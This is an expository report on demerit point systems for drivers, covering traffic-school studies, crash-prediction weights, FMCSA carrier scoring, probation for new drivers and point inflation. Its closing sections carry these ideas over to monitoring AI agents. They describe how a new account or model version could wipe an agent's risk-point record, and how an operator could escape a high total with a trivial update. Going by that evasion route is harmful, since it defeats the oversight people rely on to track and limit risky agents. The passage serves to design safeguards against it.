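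Barrett found no significant effect on injury collisions, but the data contained only 401, too few to detect a reduction of the size seen in speeding. Of the drivers who took the course, 96 per cent had no current points, so its success with them is weak evidence for letting a driver with nine points clear some by attending a class.

### California's traffic schools

California was more lenient with drivers, and its results seem to have been worse. Until July 2011, courts could dismiss a traffic citation if the driver completed traffic school. The driver received no points, and state law did not limit how often a driver could have citations dismissed this way. About 1.23 million drivers completed a course in 2005.

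*A Traffic Safety Evaluation of California's Traffic Violator School Citation Dismissal Policy* (Gebers, 2007) compared 210,015 drivers whose citations were dismissed through traffic school with 168,563 who were convicted. The traffic school group had about 5 per cent more crashes over the next year. It also had better driving records and included more women and older people, so it would be expected to have fewer crashes. After adjusting for those differences, it had 10 per cent more. An earlier study, *The Traffic Safety Impact of TVS Citation Dismissals* (Peck and Gebers, 1991), compared 38,131 traffic school drivers with 23,578 convicted ones and found almost the same adjusted difference, 10.2 per cent.

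Traffic school is unlikely to have made people drive worse. Gebers attributes the estimated 12,300 extra crashes a year mainly to dismissals keeping drivers out of the DMV's programme, which prevented about 15,000 probation actions and 6,000 penalties for breaking probation each year. But at the rates in the 2009 trial, those 21,000 actions would have prevented only about 300 crashes. The warning letters that drivers didn't receive could account for some more, but far too few to explain the rest.

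The rest must come from weaker deterrence among drivers who expected neither points nor higher insurance premiums, or from self-selection. People who drive a lot have more reason to protect their record, especially if they drive for work, and more chances to crash. Gebers adjusted for personal details such as age and sex and for driving history, but not for distance driven. This self-selection would make traffic school look harmful, whereas in England and Wales self-selection by conscientious drivers would make the course look better than it is.

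In July 2011, California limited the benefit of traffic school to one conviction in any 18 months. That conviction stays hidden from insurers and carries no point, but a second one appears on the record and counts. Gebers and Camp (2021) found in *AB 2499* that, under the new rule, drivers with a hidden conviction had about 3 per cent fewer crashes over the next year than similar drivers with an ordinary one (6.65 against 6.86 per 100 drivers). The journal version, *Traffic violator school masked convictions: California finally got it right*, was published in 2023.

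Gebers and Camp attribute the change to deterrence, because drivers now know their next conviction will bring a point. If the same kinds of people chose traffic school before and after 2011, self-selection would distort both studies equally, and the change from 10 per cent more crashes to 3 per cent fewer would reflect a real improvement. But the new rule may have changed who attended. The DMV also took over regulating all the schools at the same time, including home-study and internet courses that the courts had previously approved, so better teaching could have contributed.

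The benefit also varied between groups of drivers. Gebers and Camp divided drivers into five groups by their characteristics and past records. In the two lowest-risk groups, drivers with an ordinary conviction got 50 and 41 per cent more citations over the next year than those with a hidden conviction. The other three groups showed no significant difference.

The British and Californian studies give some support for letting a driver with a good record avoid points once, as long as the next offence counts. They do not support erasing points repeatedly or assuming that a course makes a frequent offender safe. They also do not show that the teaching itself prevents crashes. Masten and Peck found no reduction in crashes from court-run traffic schools. A Cochrane review, *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (2010), found 24 randomised trials of driver education,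 20 of them of remedial courses, but rated their quality as poor.

### The BestPoint recommendations

The BestPoint project, which produced van Schagen and Machata's handbook, recommended combining these measures in a fixed order. Klipp, Machata and van Schagen (2013), in *The EU BestPoint project*, set out four steps:

1. The authority writes to drivers whenever their total changes, and sends a warning as they approach the threshold for a course.
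2. Drivers must take an improvement course while they are still more than one severe offence away from losing their licence.
3. Drivers who reach the final threshold lose their licence for 3 to 12 months.
4. They must complete a rehabilitation course to get it back. Those with a possible alcohol or drug problem or a personality disorder should also have a medical and psychological examination.

Both courses should focus more on attitudes and behaviour than on knowledge and driving skills. Klipp and colleagues also want authorities to tell drivers about new points soon after the offence and let them check their total easily, ideally online.

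The Californian trials support warning letters and, more strongly, the loss of the licence. They also support acting before drivers reach the final threshold. SWOV notes that a points system would remove many accident-prone drivers too late, because most of their offences go unpunished.

The evidence for the two courses is weaker. Klipp and colleagues cite a review of 61 studies in which rehabilitation programmes reduced reoffending by 45.5 per cent on average. All the programmes were for drink- or drug-drivers, and many of the studies had no control group or let drivers choose whether to take part. For other offenders, they cite a German course after which 57 per cent of participants stayed free of serious or repeated offences for three years. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have done so without the course.

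Making the courses compulsory would at least remove the self-selection that complicates the British and Californian results. To find out whether the course works, an authority could also delay it for a randomly chosen group of drivers, as California did with its letters and hearings.

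## How well points predict crashes, and how offences should be weighted

The points for an offence can reflect how dangerous or blameworthy the act was, or they can predict how likely the driver is to cause harm later. Lawmakers mostly set points by the seriousness of the act, but licensing authorities use the totals as a prediction when they choose which drivers to warn or suspend. The best weights for one purpose can be poor for the other.

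### Why the two purposes call for different weights

In California, drink-driving carries two points and a signalling offence carries one. *Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk* (Gebers, 1999) grouped about 140,000 Californian drivers by their citations from 1984 to 1987 and counted their crashes over the next four years. Drivers cited for drink- or drug-driving averaged 0.25 crashes, compared with 0.37 for signalling offences and 0.40 for following too closely. Drivers with no citations averaged 0.15. In a study of 582,772 truck drivers, described in FleetOwner's *Study claims traffic violations raise risk of future crash* (2011), drivers convicted of a signalling offence were 96 per cent more likely to have a later crash.

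Drink-driving is obviously more dangerous than forgetting to signal, but the figures may not show this. Many drink-drivers lose their licence, so they probably drove less during the four years, and the figures count a scrape and a fatal collision equally. A score that predicted deaths might give drink-driving a much higher weight. However, *Modelling the relationship of driver license and offense history*, a study from Victoria, Australia, says it is not well established how far offences predict fatal and serious crashes.

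Gebers also estimated the weights that would best predict crashes of any kind, using logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \sum_j b_j x_j .$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a driver has at least one crash in the next four years. The $x_j$ are the driver's age, sex, licence class, and numbers of citations and crashes on record, and each $b_j$ is the weight that best fits the data. The table compares these weights with California's points, scaled so that a one-point citation has a weight of 1.

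| Entry on the record | California's points | Weight that best predicts crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Citation without points | 0 | 0.25 |
| Minor citation | 1 | 1 |
| Major citation, such as drink-driving | 2 | 0.6 |
| Crash | 1 if at least partly at fault, otherwise 0 | 1.7 |

A driver gets two points for either two minor citations or one major citation. But two minor citations raise the odds of a later crash by 37 per cent, while one major citation raises them by only 10 per cent.

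The conflict between blame and prediction is even clearer with crashes. Gebers found that all of a driver's earlier crashes predicted later ones better than only those the driver had helped to cause. Crashes caused by other people may indicate that a driver covers long distances or reacts badly to other people's mistakes. But most people would think it unfair to give a driver points for someone else's mistake. Age and sex also improve the prediction, but Gebers warns that using them to decide whose licence to suspend may not be legally or socially defensible.

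Choosing weights only to predict crashes would also interfere with deterrence. If California cut the points for drink-driving because convicted drink-drivers later have fewer crashes, it would reduce the penalty for a very dangerous act. An authority could avoid this by using points for penalties and a separate risk score to decide whom to warn or call to a hearing.

Authorities often have little evidence for either kind of weight. Gebers writes that the points for each offence are often a qualitative judgement "without any empirical foundation". Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño cite the road safety researchers Elvik and Vaa, who consider grading by seriousness unreliable because it is subjective.

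### Whether weighted points beat a simple count

*Relationship between Demerit Points Accrual and Crash Involvement* (Diamantopoulou, Cameron and colleagues, 1997) used records from 1991 and 1992 to predict which drivers in Victoria would be in a crash with casualties in 1993 or 1994. The starting model used age, sex, place of residence, licence type, earlier crashes and past licence suspensions. The paper tried four ways of adding offences to this model, and all four improved the prediction. Counting offences separately by type, or by the number of points they carried, worked significantly better than using total points or total offences.

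However, offences that carried more points did not always predict a higher risk of crashing. In the best model, four-point offences predicted future crashes most strongly, followed by those carrying three, one, six and two points. The data left out drink-driving and other offences that carried no points, so drink-driving cannot explain this order.

Two Canadian studies, both summarised by Gebers, also found that points based on seriousness could be improved. Chen, Cooper and Pinili (1995) analysed 1,998,347 driver records from British Columbia. At-fault crashes predicted later at-fault crashes better than convictions did, and identified up to 23 per cent more high-risk drivers. The most predictive convictions were for offences such as failing to give way and disobeying traffic signals. However, Gebers points out that the study did not show that separating offences by type worked better than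 adding them up. Hauer and colleagues (1991) compared 16 models for drivers in Ontario. The best used age, sex, individual offence types and all crashes, regardless of fault.

In California, separating offences by type helped much less. The table shows how many crashes the highest-ranked drivers in Gebers's study had over the next four years under each ranking method.

| How drivers were ranked | Crashes among the top 1,000 | Crashes among the top 10,000 |
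|---|---|---|
| At random | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| California's points | 453 | 3,619 |
| Number of citations | 506 | 3,790 |
| Citations weighted by 17 types | 510 | 3,748 |
| Number of citations and at-fault crashes | 514 | 3,774 |
| Number of citations and all crashes | 560 | 3,965 |
| 17 citation types, all crashes, age, sex and licence class | 603 | 4,206 |

A simple count of citations predicted slightly more crashes than California's points did, but the comparison somewhat favoured the count. The count included citations that courts had dismissed after traffic school, which brought no points. Each of these raised the odds of a later crash by 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for any other citation. The drivers with the most points were also the most likely to have received a warning or suspension, which may have prevented some of their crashes. Points did slightly better than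 the count on a statistical measure of fit across all drivers. Weighting offences by severity therefore made little difference.

Adding all earlier crashes to the count of citations improved predictions much more than dividing the citations into 17 types. Gebers appears to have fitted and tested the equations on the same drivers. This slightly favours the more complicated equations, so the benefit of the 17 types may be smaller than it looks.

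A single crash predicts a driver's future crashes better than a single citation does, but citations are far more common. *Using Traffic Conviction Correlates to Identify High Accident-Risk Drivers* (Gebers and Peck, 2000) reports that Californian drivers averaged 0.64 citations and 0.17 crashes over three years. Most drivers had no crash in that time, so crash records alone could not distinguish between most of them.

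Recent entries also predict crashes better than old ones, as the Quebec records suggested. *The stability of accident and collision rates among drivers* (Chipman, 1975) found that points from three or more years earlier did little to identify drivers at high or low current risk of crashing.

### Why most high-risk drivers do not crash

Gebers and Peck, whose study also appeared as a journal article in 2003, built their equation from 76,194 drivers' citations, crashes, age and other details from 1986 to 1988. They tested it by predicting crashes among 76,737 other drivers from 1989 to 1991. They chose a cut-off that flagged about as many drivers as would actually crash. The results per 1,000 drivers were as follows:

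| | Crashed | Did not crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 30 | 103 | 133 |
| Not flagged | 103 | 764 | 867 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

About 23 per cent of the 133 flagged drivers crashed, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The equation was useful, since choosing 133 drivers at random would have found only about 18 who crashed. But most of the drivers it flagged did not crash, and it missed more than three quarters of those who did.

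This happens largely because crashes are uncommon. Let $b$ be the share of all drivers who crash (the base rate), $s$ the share of those drivers whom the equation flags, and $f$ the share of crash-free drivers whom it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged driver crashes is

$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.228 \times 0.133}{0.228 \times 0.133 + 0.119 \times 0.867} \approx 0.23 .$$

If only 1 per cent of drivers crashed and $s$ and $f$ stayed the same, the result would fall to about 0.02. About 49 of every 50 flagged drivers would then not crash, even though the equation separated the two groups just as well.

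Better data would improve crash predictions only up to a point, because whether a mistake ends in a crash depends partly on luck and other people's driving. Gebers and Peck cite a 1971 estimate that even an error-free set of predictors would have a correlation of only 0.37 with drivers' crashes over three years. Their own equation reached 0.16, while a similar equation for citations reached 0.45, so driving records predict future offences much better than future crashes.

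Raising the cut-off for flagging drivers as high-risk makes each flag more reliable but misses more of the drivers who will crash. Of the 500 drivers in Victoria with the highest predicted risk, 62 (12.4 per cent) were in a casualty crash within two years. That is 16 times the rate for all drivers, but the other 438 were not in one. California's legal definition of a negligent driver covers only 0.9 per cent of drivers, whose crash rate in the following year is about 3.5 times that of drivers without points.

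Gebers and Peck argue that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the authority does to the drivers it flags. A needless warning letter does little harm, but revoking the licence of someone who would not have crashed does serious harm. This is a good reason to send letters at low point totals and reserve suspension for much higher ones.

### Allowing for distance driven

Careful professional drivers get extra points and have extra crashes because they drive long distances. In Gebers's study, holders of a commercial licence had 66 per cent higher odds of a later crash than other drivers with the same age, sex and driving record. Gebers and Peck note that most commercial licence holders are professionals who drive long distances.

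Peck and Kuan (1983), whose work Gebers summarises, found that measures of exposure, such as distance driven, predicted crashes about as well as drivers' records did. Adjusting points for distance helps to identify careless drivers, but it would make the total worse at predicting who will crash in the next year, because it removes information about exposure.

Licensing authorities rarely know how far people drive, so they use occupation or licence class as a rough substitute. California, for example, has separate points rules for drivers of heavy commercial vehicles. Under such rules, as under the European concessions for professional drivers, a part-time bus driver may get an allowance while a sales representative who drives 60,000 km a year on an ordinary licence gets none.

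### How the United States scores trucking companies

The US regulator of trucking and bus companies, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), does adjust for exposure. Its Safety Measurement System scores companies, not individual drivers, and helps it choose which ones to warn or investigate. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes seven categories, including unsafe driving, working hours, vehicle maintenance and crashes. For unsafe driving, the score is

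$$M = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{V U} ,$$

where $s_i$ is the severity of violation $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $t_i$ is a weight that falls as the violation gets older. Violations more than 24 months old no longer count. $V$ is the company's average number of vehicles, and $U$ adjusts for how far they travel. If two companies' vehicles cover similar distances, one with 100 trucks can have ten times as many weighted violations as one with 10 trucks and still get the same score. The severity weights from any one inspection can add up to at most 30 in a category, much as Spain limits the points a driver can lose in a day.

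In categories such as vehicle maintenance, FMCSA divides by the number of relevant inspections instead. Inspectors find a worn brake only when they examine a vehicle, so a company with more inspections has more chances to be caught. Speeding often causes the inspection, so the number of inspections would be a poor measure of a company's opportunities to speed, and FMCSA adjusts for the amount of driving.

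FMCSA then ranks each company against others with similar numbers of inspections, violations or crashes. Most companies become candidates for a warning or investigation at the 65th percentile for unsafe driving, working hours and crashes, and at the 80th for the other categories. Bus companies face lower thresholds, such as the 50th percentile for unsafe driving, because their crashes can have worse consequences. This lets FMCSA be stricter where more lives are at stake without changing the weight of each violation. With percentiles, however, a company can cross a threshold without changing its conduct if its competitors improve.

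In a 2014 test by FMCSA, companies over the threshold in at least one category had a 79 per cent higher future crash rate than companies over none. The system as a whole can therefore identify riskier companies, but the test does not show whether the ten-point severity scale contributes much.

Since 2020, FMCSA has left crashes out of a company's score if a review finds that the company could not have prevented them. This is fairer to companies, but it may make the score slightly less accurate if crashes caused by others predict a company's future crashes, as they do for Californian drivers.

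The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the system in 2017 and recommended a new model based on item response theory. Test designers use this theory to estimate a student's ability from which questions the student answers correctly, allowing for how much each question reveals. For trucking, the model would estimate a company's underlying safety from its violations, and the data would determine how much each violation counts. FMCSA rejected the recommendation, according to fccr.co's *FMCSA Drops IRT in Proposed Changes in Identifying Unsafe Motor Carriers*. Complicated models can be hard to put into practice, and Gebers and Peck thought their own most accurate model would be very difficult to explain to officials, legislators and the public.

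Instead, FMCSA proposed simpler weights in February 2023. Critics had called the scale from 1 to 10 "overly subjective", according to the trade article *FMCSA Proposes New Safety Monitoring Criteria for Higher Risk Fleets* (fccr.co). The Trucker reports that each violation will have a weight of 1 or 2 under the new method. The FMCSA (2024) notice also lists a greater focus on recent violations among the proposed changes.

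FMCSA will also combine more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups. It says that identifying whether a company has a safety problem matters more than counting the ways an inspector recorded it. Under the current method, a company can get a worse score if an inspector cites several codes for one fault instead of just one.

Companies have been able to preview their scores under the new weights since 2023, but FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* described the overhaul of the scoring method as pending, and the official method published in June 2026 still uses the scale from 1 to 10. The Californian results suggest that a simpler scale may not make the scores much less accurate, but this will remain uncertain until FMCSA compares the new scores with companies' later crashes.

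## Stricter limits for new drivers

Many licensing authorities set a lower points limit for people who have just passed their test, or start them with a smaller credit. New drivers crash more than others, and the authority has no driving record to judge them by. Britain's lower limit seems to have reduced repeat offending, but nobody has shown that it prevents crashes.

### The main forms

The table compares four sets of rules.

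| | Experienced drivers | New drivers | How long the stricter rule lasts | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 12 points | 6 points | 2 years from the test | back to a learner's licence, then both tests again |
| France | credit of 12 | credit of 6, plus 2 per clean year | 3 years | 6-month wait, medical and psychological examination, both tests again |
| Netherlands | no general points system | 2 serious offences | usually 5 years | driving assessment |
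| New South Wales | 13 points | 4 points, later 7 | until the full licence | 3-month suspension |

The British rule comes from the *Road Traffic (New Drivers) Act 1995*, which took effect in June 1997. Unexpired points from the learner stage count towards the 6-point limit. Driving uninsured carries at least 6 points, so new drivers can lose their licence for that offence alone. People who pass the test again after losing their licence don't go through a second probationary period.

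New drivers in France start with 6 of the 12 licence points and earn the rest. Under Prévention BTP's *Article R223-1 du Code de la route*, they gain 2 points after each clean year, or 3 a year for two years if they learned through the accompanied driving scheme. These additions stop as soon as a driver loses a point, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The driver must then go three years without another loss to reach 12 (Sécurité routière, 2019). A drink-driving conviction removes 6 points, so drivers convicted in their first year lose their licence. Experienced drivers who run out of points usually retake only the theory test, while those licensed for less than three years also retake the practical test.

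The Netherlands has applied points only to new drivers since 2002. SWOV's *What is the effect of the demerit points licence for novice drivers* lists the offences that count, which include causing an injury crash, tailgating at over 80 km/h and exceeding a motorway limit by more than 40 km/h. Drink-driving and running a red light do not count but carry other penalties.

Australian states combine lower limits with graduated licensing, in which drivers gain freedom in stages. In New South Wales, the limit is 4 points for learners and drivers on a first provisional licence (P1), and 7 for those on a second (P2). Every speeding offence carries at least 4 points for these drivers, according to NSW Government's *Learner and provisional driver demerit points*, so a learner or P1 driver is suspended after just one. Each suspension for unsafe driving on a P2 licence also delays the full licence by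 six months. The state takes a point off experienced drivers' records after a clean year, but learners and provisional drivers do not qualify, according to NSW Government's *How demerit points work*.

### Inexperience and risky disposition

A stricter limit makes sense even if new drivers are no more reckless than others, because the same offences are stronger evidence of recklessness in a driver without a long clean record. In the earlier illustration, normal drivers collect 0.15 convictions a year and reckless ones 2. If 5 per cent of new drivers are reckless, one with two convictions in the first year has about a 60 per cent chance of being reckless. For a driver who had three clean years before two convictions in the fourth, the chance is below 1 per cent, because reckless drivers hardly ever go that long without a conviction.

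A total that starts at zero cannot show this difference, because clean years leave no mark on it. France's growing credit does record them.

The other reason for probation is that new drivers crash more often. In a parliamentary answer recorded by Hansard (2002), a British minister said that as many as one in five new drivers had some sort of accident in their first year. Part of this risk comes from inexperience. An older study by TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that new drivers had far fewer accidents per mile in their second six months than in their first. It also found more accidents among drivers who tended to speed or break other driving rules, or who approved of doing so, which suggests that a risky disposition also contributes.

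New drivers crash less as they gain practice, but they also break more rules. *Novice drivers* (Kinnear, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013), a review for the British government, describes two large studies in which new drivers reported more violations as their first three years went on. A points total mostly measures rule-breaking, so it is a poor guide to which drivers still lack skill.

Suspending inexperienced drivers denies them the practice they need. But drivers with a risky disposition may already have enough skill, and the authority needs either to deter them or to find them and take them off the road.

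Most new drivers are young, so being new and being young are also hard to separate. *Traffic offending and deterrence*, a study of drivers in Victoria, found that newly licensed drivers were the clearest example of a group that penalties might not be deterring. Youth alone is unlikely to explain this, because the study included only drivers born before 1975.

### What the British Act achieved

Simpson and colleagues (2002) were the first to evaluate the New Drivers Act. They compared a 1 per cent sample of people who passed their test between 1992 and 1994 with people who passed in the Act's first 18 months. The share who offended in their second year of driving fell by a statistically significant amount, while the first-year share did not change. This is what one would expect if the Act mainly deterred drivers who already had points.

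However, Kinnear and colleagues point out that Simpson's data did not cover the full two years for any driver in the later group. In their own fuller records, an average of 6.3 per cent of those who passed in 1992–94 offended in their second year, compared with 6.2 per cent of those who passed in 1998–2000. The missing months may therefore explain much of the fall that Simpson and colleagues found. Offending by more experienced drivers rose slightly over the same period, so the Act may still have prevented a rise among new drivers.

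The evidence on repeat offending is stronger. Kinnear and colleagues counted how many new drivers collected at least 6 points in their first two years. They compared them with people who had passed the test five years earlier, counting that group's points in their fifth and sixth years of driving.

| Year in which the new drivers passed | New drivers with 6 points or more | Comparison drivers with 6 points or more |
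|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 1994 | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| 1996 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 1997 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 1998 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The share of new drivers with 6 points or more halved, while the share in the comparison group hardly changed. Deterrence is the most likely explanation. Suspensions cannot explain the drop, because drivers lose their licences only after reaching 6 points. However, the figures would look similar if police or courts had become more lenient towards new drivers at risk of losing their licences.

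Among new drivers who offended, the share with more than one offence also fell, from about 20 to 10 per cent. Incapacitation probably contributed, since a driver who loses their licence after one uninsured journey has less opportunity to commit a second offence.

The Act is less convincing as a way of finding dangerous drivers. Of the 716,583 people who passed in 2009, 1.8 per cent lost their licence under it. Insurance offences made up 35 per cent of the recorded offences of those who lost their licence, compared with 12 per cent for all new drivers who offended. The records are incomplete because the licensing agency deletes some offences when a driver passes again. Even so, the 6-point limit seems to remove many people for driving uninsured, which does not by itself mean they drove badly.

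Kinnear and colleagues found no evidence that the Act made individual drivers safer. Fewer drivers aged 17 and 18 were in injury collisions after 1997, but the number of licensed drivers of that age fell even faster. Collisions involving death or serious injury rose by around 30 per cent per licensed driver between 1997 and 1999. The researchers suggest that the Act improved safety mainly by putting young people off learning to drive. But Britain had introduced a separate theory test in 1996, which could have had the same effect. The collision data did not record how long anyone had held a licence, so the analysis missed new drivers aged 19 and over.

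Some drivers keep driving after they lose their licence. Knox and colleagues (2003) wrote to 4,966 drivers who had lost theirs under the Act. Of the 392 who replied, 20 per cent admitted driving without one, though with so few replies the true share could be quite different. Of the drivers in the 2009 group who lost their licence, 56 per cent had passed the driving test again by the end of 2012, and about one in nine of those had offended again. Kinnear and colleagues see no reason to exempt these drivers from a second probationary period.

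They also estimated the effect of extending the period to three years. About 3,200 more drivers a year would lose their licence, and another 4,200 would avoid further offences because of the threat of losing it. These estimates assume that drivers in their third year would respond as strongly as those in their first two.

### Why the Dutch scheme had no measurable effect

The Netherlands introduced a points scheme for new drivers that covered many young drivers. According to SWOV, serious crashes then fell no faster among young drivers than among older ones, and drivers with one point did not go on to drive more safely. Martensen (2025), in *Een puntenrijbewijs in Nederland?*, reports that evaluations also found no difference in offending between drivers the scheme only just covered and people of the same age it only just left out.

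*Evaluatie van de beginnersregeling* (Smit, van der Hulst and Homburg, 2018) compared drivers under the scheme with other drivers in 2012–2016. Those under it committed fewer of the listed offences but had more crashes. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of points, because less experienced drivers would be expected to crash more anyway and the data did not show how long people had been driving.

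The scheme most likely failed because of low detection. A Dutch driver gets a point only if the police stop the car, but Martensen estimates that about 95 per cent of recorded traffic offences come from automatic enforcement. Police and prosecutors must also check by hand whether a case qualifies, and Smit and colleagues found that some drivers never received points they should have had.

Many drivers didn't understand the scheme either. Smit and colleagues surveyed 493 new drivers without points. About two thirds said they knew of the scheme, but most of those wrongly thought it covered drink- or drug-driving. Among 128 drivers who had points and said they had known about the scheme beforehand, only 14 correctly identified the consequence of two points.

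Britain may have had a similar problem. Simpson and colleagues found good awareness of the Act soon after its launch, but Knox and colleagues later concluded that many new drivers did not know the rule. Examiners explained it just after telling candidates they had passed, when people are unlikely to listen carefully.

### Point limits compared with night, passenger and alcohol rules

Graduated licensing deals with inexperience more directly than points do. It typically requires a long period of supervised practice, then keeps new drivers out of the most dangerous situations for their first months of driving alone. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that it has reduced new drivers' crashes wherever governments have introduced it. Among restrictions after the test, they find the strongest case for limits on driving at night and carrying young passengers. They also expect a lower alcohol limit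 to help.

In Great Britain, banning drivers aged 17 to 19 from driving alone between 9 pm and 6 am, and from carrying passengers aged 15 to 24 unless someone older was in the car, could prevent an estimated 41 deaths and 3,809 casualties a year. A weaker version, with a curfew from 10 pm to 5 am and one young passenger allowed, could prevent 28 deaths and 2,035 casualties. These figures are projections from collision records, so they are not directly comparable with measured effects. The rules would reduce danger even among new drivers who never commit an offence, whom a point limit hardly affects.

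More recent Australian research supports graduated licensing as a package. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* compared crashes among new and older drivers before and after Queensland reformed its licensing system. Crashes fell more among new drivers. An earlier evaluation, which compared new drivers with drivers aged 25 to 35, had estimated a 13 per cent fall in crashes involving death or serious injury. In the later study, the fall in new drivers' share of such crashes was not statistically significant.

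Studies like this cannot isolate the effect of a lower point limit, because the state changed many rules at once. Britain is a better test, since the New Drivers Act came without a curfew or passenger restrictions. The British results suggest that a low limit can discourage a second offence but does not replace controlled practice.

### New versions and fresh identities

A driver can be new only once, but an AI agent can lack a record for two reasons. It may run on a model version that nobody has used before, or it may be an old agent with a new account. If the risk-point budget belongs to the account, opening a new account clears the agent's total without penalty.

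Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem among people on the early internet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* models a large group whose members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. In every round a share $\alpha$ of the members leave and newcomers replace them. Members can look up the history of any name, and they can switch to a new name for free.

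If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, so cheating does not benefit them. If members can change names freely, one can cheat, gain 1, and return as an apparent newcomer. Friedman and Resnick show that the group can still sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established members sometimes cheat them.

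Suppose established members cheat newcomers with probability $q$. Each time, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, while the established member gains 1. Since a newcomer meets an established member with probability $1-\alpha$, and an established member meets a newcomer with probability $\alpha$, being new costs

$$q\left[2(1-\alpha) + \alpha\right] = q(2-\alpha)$$

compared with being established. A cheat pays this cost only if still in the group next round, which has probability $1-\alpha$. Cheating therefore stops paying when

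$$q(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha) \ge 1 .$$

If a tenth of the members leave each round ($\alpha=0.1$), $q$ must be at least 0.58, so established members have to cheat newcomers more than half the time. The average payoff falls only slightly, from 1 to $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or about 0.95, but honest newcomers bear the loss.

If a large group trusts newcomers until somebody cheats and then distrusts them for a while, the distrust never ends, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that when people make occasional mistakes and can freely take new names, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

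A small starting budget for new agents resembles what Friedman and Resnick call a slow start, in which newcomers begin with low stakes. They find slow starts less efficient than dues, because restricting a newcomer wastes value that dues would transfer to someone else. But in their model, reputation only motivates people to behave and does not reveal how skilled or safe they are. A slow start for an untested agent also produces information about its skill and safety, which may justify the lost work.

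They also consider charging an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would exclude the poor. Their other remedy is a trusted intermediary that gives each person a single, permanent pseudonym for each community, without revealing who holds it. The equivalent for agents would be to attach the record to the person or company that runs them, so that a new account starts with the old total. A company that issues all of its own agents' accounts can do this without an intermediary. It then has no reason to suspect that every new account belongs to a past offender, though it may still know little about a new model.

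Licensing authorities differ on which changes give a driver a fresh start. In Britain, learner points carry over to the full licence, and passing a test for another type of vehicle, such as a lorry, does not start a new probationary period (*Penalty points (endorsements)*). In Canberra, points return to zero when a learner gets a provisional licence, but carry over from a provisional to a full licence (Access Canberra, *Demerit points and suspensions*). All these rules assume that the same person is driving before and after the change.

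That assumption can fail for an agent. An agent may keep its name but behave quite differently after its model is replaced, and even a change to its instructions may affect its behaviour. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed. It would be more useful to give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare how often each earns points, and for what.

If the new version of an agent differs substantially from the old one, it should count as a new driver in one respect, because the old version's clean record is no longer good evidence about it. But the old points should not automatically disappear. If every update cleared them, an operator could escape a high total with a trivial change, much as Friedman and Resnick's cheats change their names. The operator could keep the points in force until tests show that the update has corrected the behaviour that earned them.

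Probation would also need a different length for agents. Drivers need years because convictions are rare, while an agent may take thousands of actions a day. If each action independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning a point, an agent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 actions without one. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would complete 3,000 in a day and a half. But if it makes a large payment only once in 10,000 actions, it would probably finish probation without making one. The operator would therefore need to count each kind of risky action separately, and keep the limits on those the agent has hardly tried.

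Probation gives new drivers time to improve with practice. This reason is weaker for an AI agent whose model does not change during use, because the model will not improve through practice, although the operator may learn from its mistakes and correct its instructions. For such an agent, probation mainly limits the harm it can do while the operator learns how it behaves.

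## How points change meaning: inflation, discretion and transfer

Twelve points on a licence may reflect quite different driving in one year than in another. Point inflation here means a rise in the points recorded, or a fall in what each point signifies, without a matching change in how dangerous the conduct is. It is not a standard term in road safety research.

To see where inflation comes from, split the conviction rate in the earlier formula for a driver's average total into the offences committed each year, $c$, and the share of them that end in points, $p$. With $w$ points per offence and a lifetime of $L$ years, the average total is

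$$\bar{R} = c \, p \, w \, L .$$

Only $c$ describes what the driver does. If any of the other three rises, the total rises too, and a driver whose behaviour hasn't changed moves closer to losing the licence.

### More points for the same offence

On 1 March 2017, Britain doubled the penalty for using a hand-held phone while driving, from 3 points and a £100 fine to 6 points and £200, although the offence had not become twice as dangerous. An experienced driver now reached the 12-point threshold after two such offences instead of four, and a new driver lost their licence after one.

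Governments can have good reasons to raise the points for an offence. If 3 points understated the danger of phone use, totals recorded after the change are a better guide to risk than earlier ones. But the two are hard to compare, because a driver with 6 points might have committed two phone offences in 2016 but only one in 2018. British points count for three years, so the same record could contain both old and new scores until 2020.

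During Easter, Christmas and other holiday periods, New South Wales doubles the demerit points for speeding, illegal phone use and not wearing a seat belt or motorcycle helmet. A phone offence normally carries 5 points, so committing one during these periods gives an experienced driver 10 of the 13 points that lead to suspension.

Offences may well do more harm on crowded holiday roads, and doubling the points may deter some people. But the extra points count for as long as any others, so two drivers who committed the same offence a day apart can look very different to the authority long after the holiday. Queensland also doubles points, but only when a driver repeats certain offences within a year. This is easier to defend if the total is supposed to identify risky drivers, because a repeat offence, unlike the date of a public holiday, is evidence about the driver.

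### More offences detected

Better detection can raise point totals as much as a higher score per offence, without any change in the law. In Quebec, accidents became less frequent between 1985 and 1996, while convicted offences stayed at about 17 per 100 drivers a year. Pinquet and colleagues attribute this contrast to the growing number of radars and other control devices. On this account, drivers committed fewer offences, but the police caught a larger share of them. In several shorter periods, recorded offences rose while accidents fell, possibly because the police had stepped up traffic control.

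Pinquet and colleagues expect the share of offences that the police record to vary more over time than the share of recorded offences that end in a conviction. If the recorded share rose by a quarter while convictions stayed level, drivers would be committing a fifth fewer offences.

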